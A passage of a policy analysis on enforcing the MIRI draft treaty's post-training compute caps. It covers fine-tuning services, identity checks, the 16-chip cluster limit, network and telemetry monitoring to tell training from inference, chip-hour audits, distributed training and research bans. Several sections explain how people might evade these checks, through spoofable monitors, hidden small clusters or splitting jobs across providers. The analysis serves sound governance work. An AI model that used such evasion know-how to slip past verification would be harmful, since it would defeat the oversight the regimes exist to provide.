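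Customers can't get dedicated chips anonymously in a few minutes, which helps a regulator. Fireworks requires a consultation before it provides them, so it will usually know who is running a job of 10²² FLOP, and roughly why, before the job begins.

Timing is harder because a large run could take only hours. Fireworks claims to be one of the few organisations outside the leading AI companies to have run reinforcement learning across more than 10,000 chips. If those were H100s at 30% of full speed, they would perform 10²³ operations in about nine hours. A report filed a week later would help an investigation but would not stop the run. Advance approval, as in the MIRI draft, depends on the customer estimating the FLOP before the run. Reinforcement learning makes this hard because models often change how long they reason as they train, and OpenAI tells customers to expect large swings.

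A service could avoid the problem by enforcing a compute limit while a job runs. OpenAI already lets customers pause a job, which saves the model, and later resume it from the same point. The same function could automatically pause a job when it reaches its approved FLOP and keep it paused until the customer gets approval for more.

Reporting would also need a legal basis that overrides promises of confidentiality. Thinking Machines commits to protecting customers' data and not training on it, but its terms allow disclosure when the law requires it, with advance notice to the customer where possible. The MIRI draft would require all training code and data, and the data is the sensitive part for most companies. A law that required only the customer's name, the base model and the FLOP count would reveal less.

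### Identity checks

A service can count FLOP per customer accurately only if it knows who each customer is. Current requirements are light. To start a job on Fireworks, a customer needs an API key, a supported model, suitable data and, for reinforcement learning, a way to score the answers (Fireworks AI). Thinking Machines forbids customers to hide their identity or to sell API keys without its consent. It also requires them to confirm that they are not on a sanctions list, or at least half owned by anyone who is. These rules depend on customers telling the truth. Anthropic's allegation that distillers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that such promises may do little to stop a determined company.

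The closest American precedent is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, using details such as names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office. President Trump then revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting requirement, but the identity checks rested mainly on an order he had signed in January 2021.

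Even a finished version might have missed many fine-tuning services. The proposal covered infrastructure on which customers can run software they choose. That clearly includes rented clusters, but it may not include a service to which the customer sends only examples and a grader, so a law on post-training would need to name such services explicitly.

The US government has since taken a different approach with its November 2026 export rule on linked data centres, which limits remote use of chips. Its threshold of about 760 H100-equivalents is far above the level that matters for a post-training cap. A company using 760 H100s at 30% of full speed would perform 10²³ operations in about five days. A chip threshold also works better for dedicated capacity than for shared services, where a customer has no fixed number of chips.

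To enforce a post-training limit, I would make identity checks stricter for larger jobs. Most experiments take only a few dollars' worth of training, and a payment card and a verified email address could be enough for those. Above a threshold such as 10²¹ FLOP, the provider could ask for company registration or a passport, and for the identity of the account's real owner. This would do nothing about small harmful jobs, such as removing a model's refusals. A government worried about those would have to require identity checks on every customer, which would help it investigate afterwards but would rarely give the provider a reason to refuse a job.

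### Approved graders and purposes

A regulator could instead restrict what customers may train for. It might approve a list of graders, such as programs that check mathematical answers or the format of legal documents, and ask providers to refuse others. This is feasible on Bedrock, where custom graders run on AWS's systems and customers can choose from seven templates. But it would largely rule out services like the Fireworks Training API, whose customers write their own training loops and often need new graders.

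A provider also learns little about a customer's purpose from the grader. Fireworks describes how Factory, a software company, trained two small adapters to find passwords and other secrets that programmers had accidentally left in code. At a 5% false alarm rate, the tuned model found about 70% of real secrets, compared with about 59% for GPT-5.5. A security team training such a model to remove secrets and a thief training one to collect them could use identical data and graders.

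A ban on a few purposes, such as designing biological weapons, seems more workable than a list of approved ones. It would give providers a clear reason to refuse when the data makes the aim obvious, without requiring them to approve every other customer's aims. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) already forbids such uses of the company's open-weight models, including modified versions. A law would add a duty to check for prohibited uses. Whether tuning a model for a customer counts as research that the MIRI draft would restrict is a separate question.

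### Keeping tuned weights on the service

A ban on exporting weights would make more difference than the other duties, because the tuned model would stay where the provider can monitor its use and switch it off. Bedrock already appears to work this way. Thinking Machines' terms let customers download the open models it designates, but not its proprietary models unless it expressly agrees.

For open models, a ban would require several services to change how they do business. Tinker's terms give departing customers 30 days to download their weights, unless the company ended the contract because they broke its rules. A customer disqualified by a new law could therefore still download their model, unless the law overrode that right.

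A customer could partly evade even a strict ban by distilling the tuned model into a public copy of its base model. The provider would see the queries used for this, but they might look like ordinary use.

The ban would be a considerable burden on honest customers. A hospital may want to run its model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. Any customer who can't take the weights away also depends on one provider's prices and on its willingness to keep the base model running. Tinker retired nearly 20 models on 12 June 2026 alone. A lighter version of the ban would apply only to models that had received more than, say, 10²² FLOP of post-training, which would exempt nearly all current customers.

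### Closed models

With a closed model, the vendor can enforce any of these limits because nobody else has the weights. When OpenAI retires a base model for commercial reasons, customers lose every version they have tuned. A company that built its product on a tuned o4-mini couldn't move the model to another provider. If a law required OpenAI to cap the FLOP each customer could use for training, a customer who reached the cap couldn't continue training o4-mini anywhere else.

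Some closed models have more than one host. When OpenAI moved to stop fine-tuning GPT-4o on its own platform, Microsoft told customers that they could move their training data to its Foundry service and continue there with the same code. Microsoft planned to keep tuned versions running until 31 March 2027, more than two months after OpenAI's shutdown date. A rule that named only the developer would not cover Microsoft's service, so it would have to include every company licensed to fine-tune the model. There are few such companies, and all are bound by contracts with the developer.

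A fine-tuning service's limits apply only to the models it offers. A customer whom OpenAI turned away could still fine-tune an open-weight model such as Kimi or Qwen, though the result might be weaker where the closed model had a lead. That lead is usually about half a year, so a refusal hinders the customer somewhat in the most demanding fields and much less in routine work.

A rule that worked only for closed models would also cover less of the fine-tuning business than it would have a year ago. OpenAI's decision to end self-serve fine-tuning removes one of the largest services for modifying closed models, and the services still adding models are mostly adding open ones.

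### Open models on a service

A customer who is refused by one fine-tuning service can easily take an open model to another. When the fine-tuning service Tinker stopped offering Kimi K2.5 in July 2026, the weights remained public, and anyone who had saved an adapter could attach it to another copy of the model. Together AI, a similar service, lets customers download either the adapter or the merged model. Providers also compete to make switching easy. AWS, for instance, designed its open-weight service to work with code written for OpenAI's.

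A customer could avoid a limit by choosing a provider in another country, or by training on rented or owned chips, where no fine-tuning service would see the work. How much this weakens the limit depends on how many countries join. The MIRI draft would require every member government to monitor clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, including those of any commercial fine-tuning service. Services would then be a convenient place to enforce a rule that applied to the chips anyway. If only the United States acted, customers abroad could send the same data to a provider outside its reach, and American providers would lose the business.

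Rules attached to the weights are weaker still. Thinking Machines released its model Inkling in July 2026 with the full weights on Hugging Face, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that customers could tune it on Tinker from the start. The company says anyone who downloads the model accepts its usage policy. But the operator of an independent copy, *Inkling*, points out that the Apache licence in the files neither contains that policy nor makes it a condition of use. Someone who downloaded that copy might never see the company's rules, and might dispute that they applied.

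A duty on the service can still make harmful fine-tuning harder and leave a record. Moving to another service takes time, and the alternatives may be slower or more expensive, especially for models with a trillion parameters, which few providers can train. A customer who leaves after the service asks for identification also leaves a trace. If a harmful model turns up later, investigators could ask which accounts had trained on similar data. That seems worth having, though it would help investigators more than it would prevent misuse.

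### Totals across providers

A single customer could also run successive training jobs on different providers, for example by training on Fireworks, downloading the weights and continuing on Tinker. Each provider would see an ordinary job. If providers report a customer at *r* FLOP and the legal cap is *C*, the customer needs at least *C*/*r* providers to reach the cap without appearing in any report. Under the MIRI draft's figures, that is ten providers. Lowering the reporting threshold to 10²¹ FLOP would raise the number to a hundred, which is more than the number of services that can train very large models.

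To add up each customer's jobs across providers, an agency would need reports from all providers and a reliable way to match customers, such as company registration numbers. Subsidiaries and contractors complicate this, as they do for export controls. The agency would also hold a list of which companies are training which models and how intensively, and competitors and foreign intelligence services would want that list. Limiting the reports to names, base models and FLOP would reduce the damage from a leak.

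A rule that also counted a model's teachers, meaning the models that supplied some of its training data, would cover many more people. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last stage of Inkling's training, so each Tinker customer who tuned Inkling would have to account for Moonshot's work. A provider can reasonably report what happened on its own machines, and I would not ask it for more.

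### The burden on ordinary customers

Customers now routinely fine-tune models. In a July 2026 press release carried by Fortune (2026), Fireworks claims that 95% of the tokens it serves come from specialised models. Vercel tuned a model to repair errors in generated code, and Heidi, a medical company, tuned one to write up doctors' notes. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained Kimi K3 on long legal tasks and raised its score on a legal benchmark from 10.8% to 19.7%.

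Most such customers would fall below a reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. The few who crossed it would be companies like Thomson Reuters, which could handle the paperwork. A service that enforced the MIRI draft's cap, however, would have to turn away some of its largest legitimate customers.

The draft's approval process would also slow customers who use between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. Fireworks says its customers can shorten model development from weeks to hours by training, testing and retraining on one platform. If two inspectors had to approve each run in writing, a company that wanted to adjust its grader after seeing the results might wait longer for permission than for the training. Inspectors could instead approve a FLOP budget for each customer's project, and the service would enforce the budget and report any change of purpose. This would remove most of the waiting without giving up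 much oversight.

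## Post-training on hardware that no one monitors

A modifier who owns enough chips can train an open-weight model without any company seeing the job. To address this, the MIRI draft would let people keep small groups of AI chips anywhere, but would require every larger group to be in a facility that its government had declared to the coalition's technical agency, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. How well this would limit post-training depends on how much a modifier could do with the largest group that nobody inspects.

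### The 16-chip rule

The draft sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job over any network. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one university building would be over the limit, as would one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 systems.

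Governments would have 120 days to find and declare these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give the agency 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller owners might have to send their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, because many firms already rent computing this way.

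The ban on large training runs would also apply to chips outside the declared sites, but no inspector would routinely check them.

### What 16 chips can do

An H100 performs about 1.98×10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them perform about 3.17×10¹⁶. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips reach half that speed in practice, or 1.58×10¹⁶. The time needed for 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval, is then

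10²² ÷ 1.58×10¹⁶ ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Multiplying by ten gives the other thresholds. The last column of the table assumes slower computation, with 16-bit arithmetic and the 30% utilisation that Thomson Reuters mentions as a simple default.

| Compute | Status in the MIRI draft | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval needed above this | 7.3 days | 24 days |
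| 10²³ FLOP | Post-training banned above this | 73 days | 8 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All training banned above this | 2 years | 6.7 years |

Scher and colleagues calculate the first and last rows using the faster assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic. They conclude that people could reach 10²² FLOP on undeclared chips, but that reaching 10²⁴ would be somewhat impractical. They do not discuss the middle row, which matters most for post-training. Ten weeks is an ordinary length for a serious project, and even eight months would not deter a determined company. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a large new model but does little to prevent post-training at the cap.

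Sixteen similar chips would complete the final training of DeepSeek's R1 in 107 days and the whole effort, including the trial model R1-Zero, in just over a year.

Developers already do reinforcement learning on clusters of this size. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on teaching language models to reason in Cantonese, describes one run on a 30-billion-parameter model. The run took 1,223 chip-hours over 76.4 hours, so it used 16 chips. Even if those were H100s running at full 16-bit speed, the total would be 4.4×10²¹ FLOP, less than half of what the MIRI draft allows without approval.

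### Why 16 and not 8

Scher and colleagues chose 16 as a compromise. Very few individuals own that many H100s, so nobody would break the rule with a few old games consoles. They also think that training on this scale probably poses little risk as long as the draft's limits on research hold. A lower limit would give inspectors more places to find, and they expect that even 16 would be hard to enforce.

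They suggest that the agency might later have to lower the limit to, for example, 8 H100-equivalents. This would double every duration in the table. Post-training at the cap would take 146 days instead of 73 on the faster assumptions, and the owner of a single eight-chip server would still be within the rules. For 10²³ FLOP to take two years, as 10²⁴ does now, the limit would have to fall to 1.6 H100-equivalents. Many small laboratories and some private workstations would then be subject to inspection, although most of the runs this would stop are harmless.

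Better methods would have the same effect as a looser limit. If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years to hold back the same models. They would rather restrict research than end up monitoring people's home computers, which they think would be wrong even if it were possible.

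### Finding large and small clusters

Large clusters are much easier to find than small ones, but they finish a run much faster. The table shows how hard Scher and colleagues judge a cluster is to find and how long it would need for 10²³ FLOP, using their assumptions about speed and no losses from connecting more chips.

| Chips (H100s) | Time to reach 10²³ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
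| 100,000 | 17 minutes | Easy: the buildings and power use are hard to hide, and many sites are public |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | Probably fairly easy for intelligence agencies |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | Unclear |
| 100 | 12 days | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 73 days | Difficult |

Satellite images and electricity records help with the top rows. For the lower rows, governments would rely on ordinary police and administrative work. They could require owners to report their clusters, go through chip sellers' records, interview the technicians who build data centres and reward whistleblowers. The draft also asks governments to make reasonable efforts to track sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but does not ask them to register every chip.

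There is little evidence on how well these methods would work for the smallest clusters, since no government has tried to count them. Regulators would probably have to rely mainly on a sales register. Sixteen H100s are expensive and sold by few suppliers, so a regulator could know who had bought the chips without ever detecting the cluster in use. Chips that changed hands before the register began are harder to trace, and Barnett warns that smuggled ones may leave no formal records.

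The locations of the sites at the top of the table are known, and a run as large as the cap allows takes less than an hour there, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing at every moment.

### Telling training from inference

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions, would stay legal under the draft, so inspectors at a declared site would need to distinguish it from training. The most developed idea for doing this is to monitor the network.

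Large-scale training runs many copies of a model on separate groups of chips. Each copy computes changes to its weights from different text, and the copies exchange these changes to stay identical. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates this traffic for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the changes come to 1.34 terabytes. Each group sends and receives that much about every ten seconds, or roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second. In inference, a group of 72 chips only has to transfer the text it reads and writes, which the paper estimates at about 10⁶ bytes per second. A cap on network speed between those two figures would let a company serve customers but make large training runs impractically slow.

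A proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second on traffic between machines was tested on two machines with two chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between them, and text inference about 10 kilobytes. Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks of around 700 kilobytes per second. A training method that synchronises the copies of the model only once every 500 steps cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its occasional bursts still stood out clearly. The experiment was tiny, and the software's developers describe it as trivially spoofable because it runs on the inspected company's own machines. A working version would need hardware that the company could not alter.

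Readings from the chips themselves could also help detect training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses readings such as memory use and power draw. It first decides whether a chip is doing machine learning and, if so, whether it is training or running a model. The second step uses the proportions between readings and how they change over time, and ignores how hard the chip is working. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that power readings and similar outside measurements would be difficult to rely on against a government determined to cheat.

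Until such tools are secure, the draft calls for continuous on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, and for any chips the inspectors cannot check to be switched off. One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Scher and colleagues think chips that can report reliably from a distance probably need another two to five years of development.

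### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

A network limit works well for pre-training but badly for reinforcement learning, which depends on the model writing answers, a form of inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers use the same software for this as for serving customers. They also have to generate new answers after every update, because the old ones came from an earlier version of the model.

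Several teams have measured how much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, whose developers used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to update the weights. They estimate that inference used about five times as much chip capacity as training. *History Rhymes* (2025) timed the reinforcement learning of a mathematics model and a coding model.

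| Training job | Share spent generating answers |
|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion parameters | 71% of machines |
| *History Rhymes*, mathematics model | 91% of time |
| *History Rhymes*, coding model | 84% of time |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30 billion parameters, early stage | 23% of time |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30 billion parameters, later stage | 87% of time |

The share spent writing answers rises with their length. In the later Cantonese stage, answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, and a few reached the 16,384-token limit while the other chips waited. When *History Rhymes* allowed answers of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. These are shares of time or machines, so they overstate the share of arithmetic. Memory speed usually limits how fast a chip writes text, and in one measured step the chip that finished first was idle for about 76% of the answering phase.

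To an inspector, most chips in a reinforcement learning job may therefore look as if they are serving customers, and the classifier would be correct if it labeled their work inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that network limits may not work for reinforcement learning, or for adapters, which produce less traffic, and they leave both questions to later work.

Network limits also do not restrict training that fits inside one group of fast-linked chips. Serving a large model requires such a group, and Scher and Thiergart give 128 chips as an example. Under the assumptions above, a group of 128 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in nine days. It would need three months to reach 10²⁴, so network limits again constrain new large models more than post-training.

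### Accounting for every chip-hour

A more promising approach for post-training is to check the declared work itself. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre logs everything its chips do and a verifier re-runs a sample of the jobs. The centre must also show that the hours it cannot account for are too few for a banned run.

The post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP is a tenth of the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling on new models, so a developer could reach it with a tenth as much unlogged chip time. A site with 1,000 H100s would need about 280 hours, or 39% of a month, to reach the ceiling, so a log covering two thirds of the chip time would rule that out. The same site would need only 28 hours to reach the post-training cap, so the log would have to cover more than 96% of the month. With 100,000 chips, a gap of 0.04% of the month would be enough to reach the cap.

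Re-running jobs could also help inspectors distinguish reinforcement learning from serving a model to users. Suppose a company declares that a group of chips spent the week serving a particular public model. If the chips were instead generating answers for reinforcement learning, the model would have changed after every update, so the declared version should give different answers when inspectors repeat the work. Small differences between chips and software used to make exact comparison difficult, but MIRI reports that its researcher Naci Cankaya has shown that an auditor who knows the details of the setup can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware.

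This would be expensive and slow to set up. Scher and Thiergart call it a tall order, since two rival governments would need a data centre that both trust not to leak the material being checked. Inspectors would also need access to customers' questions and answers, or some way to check them without reading them. But unlike a network limit, it tests whether the weights changed, which is what matters.

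### Training spread over distant machines

The discussion so far has assumed that the chips are in one place, but developers have been learning to train models on machines connected by ordinary internet links. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two approaches that policy debates often confuse. Distributed training splits the work among several clusters, while decentralised training uses machines provided by a community of volunteers or paid contributors. Decentralised training is harder to govern because no single owner can stop it, and Kryś and colleagues warn that both approaches make training harder to detect and shut down.

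Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because the machines that write answers don't need to communicate with one another, and the answers are short pieces of text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained this way on machines spread around the world. The developers worked openly and showed that such training is feasible, and nothing suggests that they meant to avoid any rule.

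Pre-training over long distances is harder, but it has also reached a relevant size. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists Covenant-72B as the largest published run to use infrequent synchronisation. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and matched the quality of Meta's Llama-2-70B from 2023. Training it took 4.8×10²³ FLOP, nearly five times the draft's post-training cap and about half its ceiling for new models. Rahman, who works at MIRI, considers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to distribute than pre-training.

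Sceptics think unmonitored hardware defeats the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control of the world's computers. This goes too far for large new models, because synchronising thousands of small sites is expensive and involves many people, and a government can raise the cost and the chance of discovery without controlling every computer. The argument is stronger for post-training near the cap, which needs neither thousands of sites nor a network.

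### A limit on memory

The MIRI draft originally measured unmonitored clusters only by their speed. But a model also has to fit in the chips' memory, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A cluster within the speed limit could therefore hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could.

In April 2026, MIRI added a second limit, under which a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s, must also be declared, whatever its speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimated that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model across small sites and require five times as many sites. More sites mean more technicians who might report the operation. Rahman's full paper the following month kept the fivefold figure but lowered the estimated cost increase to roughly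 50%.

MIRI's announcement overstated the evidence when it said the change closed the loophole. Developers can split one model among several machines, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* points out that machines with little memory can then take part without limiting the model's size. Barnett says only that a memory limit might be enough, and that governments might otherwise have to monitor smaller clusters. Rahman concludes that existing technical measures are not enough and recommends combining the memory limit with chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections.

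The estimates also come from a simulation. Rahman fitted its main assumptions to experiments on models of at most 16 billion parameters, trained as at most 16 copies, and extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the finding that training across small sites can exceed the existing and proposed thresholds to be robust, but says the exact figures become very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether the memory limit adds 50% or 100% to the cost matters less than whether either increase would deter someone who wanted to evade it.

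The memory limit would also burden honest owners. A laboratory with 17 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, in the 80-gigabyte version, would have 1,360 gigabytes of memory and exceed the limit. Its computing power would be only about 5.4 H100-equivalents, a third of what the speed limit allows.

For post-training, the limit would matter mostly to people who modify the largest open models, whose weights take up about a terabyte. Updating all of those weights normally requires several times as much memory, because the chips must also store the changes and a running record of earlier ones, so the job would not fit in an unmonitored cluster. Training an adapter might fit, because it needs little memory beyond what the frozen weights take up. A model with 35 billion parameters, like the one Thomson Reuters used for its smaller system, would fit comfortably with either method.

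## Post-training methods as restricted research

Besides its FLOP limits, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit the invention and sharing of better training methods. Article VIII defines the research that governments would restrict, and Article IX describes how they would check that it had stopped. Both are hard to apply to post-training because one person with a few chips can invent a useful new method.

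### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII applies only to research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make the treaty harder to verify. It covers four kinds of work. Two concern making and designing better AI chips, and the other two affect post-training:

- improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed to develop such systems
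- methods for training across scattered machines that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored sites, and any training method designed to evade the FLOP limits

Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for particular tasks, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

The Research Controls division of the coalition's technical agency would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research, give the division access to it, and stop prohibited research. The draft assigns no topics to either class. Researchers could ask the division where their project falls, and the agency's head could change the boundaries in an emergency under the same thirty-day rule as the FLOP limits.

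The ban covers helping with prohibited research as well as doing it. Governments could not assist, encourage or share such work, and the forms of help listed in Article VIII include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and providing controlled tools or chips. Scher and colleagues made the list this broad to deal with cases such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would be responsible for its part.

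It is less clear whether Article VIII covers better ways of using a finished model. The draft separately defines "methods used to create frontier models", which include post-training, reinforcement learning algorithms and ways of choosing or generating data. The definition leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting (writing better instructions). But Article VIII doesn't use the defined phrase, and Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the prohibition would need to cover advances in inference algorithms too. Someone who found a better way to have a model attempt a problem many times and pick its best answer couldn't tell from the draft whether the work was restricted.

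### The list of approved techniques

For runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would compare the training code with the agency's list of approved techniques. Scher and colleagues also expect the list to help uncover violations, since an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify a research ban and rates reviewing the code run on large clusters as especially valuable. A group could invent a method on a small secret cluster, but would want a large cluster to train with it, where reviewers could spot it. Software could do much of the review, so that inspectors would not have to read a company's code. The check fails if the group both invents and uses the method on hidden chips.

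That weakness matters more for post-training than for training a new model. A modifier could reach the post-training cap in about ten weeks using sixteen H100s, which nobody would inspect, and so might never have to show anyone the code.

The draft contains no starting list and doesn't say how detailed the entries should be, though the level of detail would largely determine how strict the list is. An entry such as "reinforcement learning with a grader" would allow almost any new algorithm of that kind. If the list named exact algorithms, a company might need permission to change how it averages scores. Cursor's method for Composer 2.5, which inserts a hint where the model went wrong, would probably be allowed under the broad entry but not under the narrow ones. The agency could add techniques, but the United States and China could each veto additions.

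### Five cases

A hospital that tunes an open model on its patient records with a known method would not violate Article VIII. The work serves a medical purpose and the hospital invents nothing, so only the FLOP limits apply, and the agency could relax those for medical technology. If the hospital's engineers found and published a way for models to learn much more from a few hundred records, their purpose would still be medical, but the method would probably work just as well on legal files or computer code.

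A firm that scales up reinforcement learning for coding with known methods, as Cursor largely did, would reach the FLOP cap before it broke the research rules. A firm that develops new methods could argue that programming is a specific application, like drug discovery, but this argument is weak because programming is a large part of AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might prevent models that could automate AI research by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research ability. Cursor trained mostly on code, so it would break such a rule at any scale.

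The student who publishes a training algorithm that uses less compute is closest to what Article VIII targets, but the article covers only methods that "dramatically" reduce compute and doesn't define the word. A threefold saving, which is a year's progress at the rate Scher and colleagues use, would be a reasonable threshold. However, ten papers that each improved efficiency by 12% would together give the same saving without any of them reaching the threshold.

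If the division prohibited a student's method, her government would also have to stop her professor from supervising the work, a journal from publishing it and a website from hosting the code. Article IX asks each government to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries of prohibited methods and to impose penalties in proportion to the violation, which Scher thinks could plausibly include prison. He also suggests that high-risk researchers register their plans in advance, though he admits it is hard to predict where a line of research will lead.

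A fine-tuning service might release a free library of training software. Releasing a library that only packages known methods hardly counts as research, although it would let many more people use those methods. The draft's ban on providing "controlled tools" might still cover it, because the draft does not define the term. A library that coordinates training over home internet connections would be much more likely to fall under the restriction on training across scattered machines. A library limited to approved techniques could help with enforcement, because inspectors would recognise the code.

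The last case is a safety team that trains models not to deceive their users. The treaty is meant to serve the same goal, but training a model to report its mistakes honestly may also make it better at long tasks. Article VIII has no explicit exemption for safety research, and the exceptions in Article IV mention safety evaluations, which test models without necessarily retraining them. An overly strict reading would also prolong the halt, because Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years, which requires training models.

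### Known methods and new ones

A research ban can affect only methods that nobody has yet discovered or shared. Modifiers can already use many public methods, including low-rank adapters and those described in DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 and Cursor's technical report on Composer 2. Governments can't recall these methods, for the same reason they can't recall released weights. Article VIII doesn't exempt earlier publications, so on a literal reading a government might have to stop a university from teaching a published method that the division had prohibited. Exempting everything published before the treaty took effect would do little to weaken the ban.

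Some of the known methods are private. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. After allowing for release date, they estimated that Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Some of that difference probably reflects unpublished know-how. If a company published it, people modifying models elsewhere would benefit even though nobody had discovered anything new. Stopping such publications might be easier than stopping discoveries, because companies already have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

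People could also get more out of known methods. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got about 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. This gap includes everything they could not explain, including specialisation and luck. If even a small part of it came from careful tuning and good choice of data, modifiers could keep improving models for some time using only published methods.

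### How fast new methods arrive

The faster methods improve, the more a cap depends on a research ban. Barnett reports estimates of yearly improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. That range is too wide to show how necessary a ban is, partly because the estimates measure different things.

The threefold figure comes from a study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The sixtyfold figure is the top of the range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It measures how quickly developers can match an earlier model's abilities with less training compute. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic called this an overestimate, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks and to have had reasoning training. The post's writer replied that reasoning training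 is itself progress in methods. That seems right, but reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which may offset part of the saving in training.

Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that progress is only about 1.6-fold a year if the data and model size stay fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of sixfold, but its results range from no progress to fiftyfold. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

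The table applies these rates to Composer 2. Cursor used an estimated 40 to 170 times the MIRI draft's post-training cap. The last column shows how long it would take for a run at the cap to do the same work.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years until a legal run could match Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 8 to 11 |
| The rate in the MIRI draft | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 3.4 to 4.7 |
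| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across the field | About 3.5-fold | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Leading models, excluding distilled ones | 6-fold (central) | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold | 0.9 to 1.9 |

None of these estimates isolates post-training, so the last column is only a rough guide. It also assumes that progress would continue at the same rate under a compute cap. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

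Epoch AI also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. This would make a ban much harder to write, because regulators would have to decide whether making more and better practice tasks, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5, counts as improving a "method". Scher thinks such improvements could be hard to detect or define, and suggests limits on AI-generated data or on the subjects the data covers.

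Finke (2026) likewise assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute cap alone would not pause AI. The results of Mertens and colleagues support him for models below today's frontier, where everyone would be working under a cap. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but methods count for more below it. In January 2023, reaching a score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, on their version of MMLU-Pro took about 1.3×10²³ FLOP. A later model from a major developer reached the same score with about 2.5×10²¹ FLOP, or 50 times less. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would need approval to train the first model from scratch but not the second.

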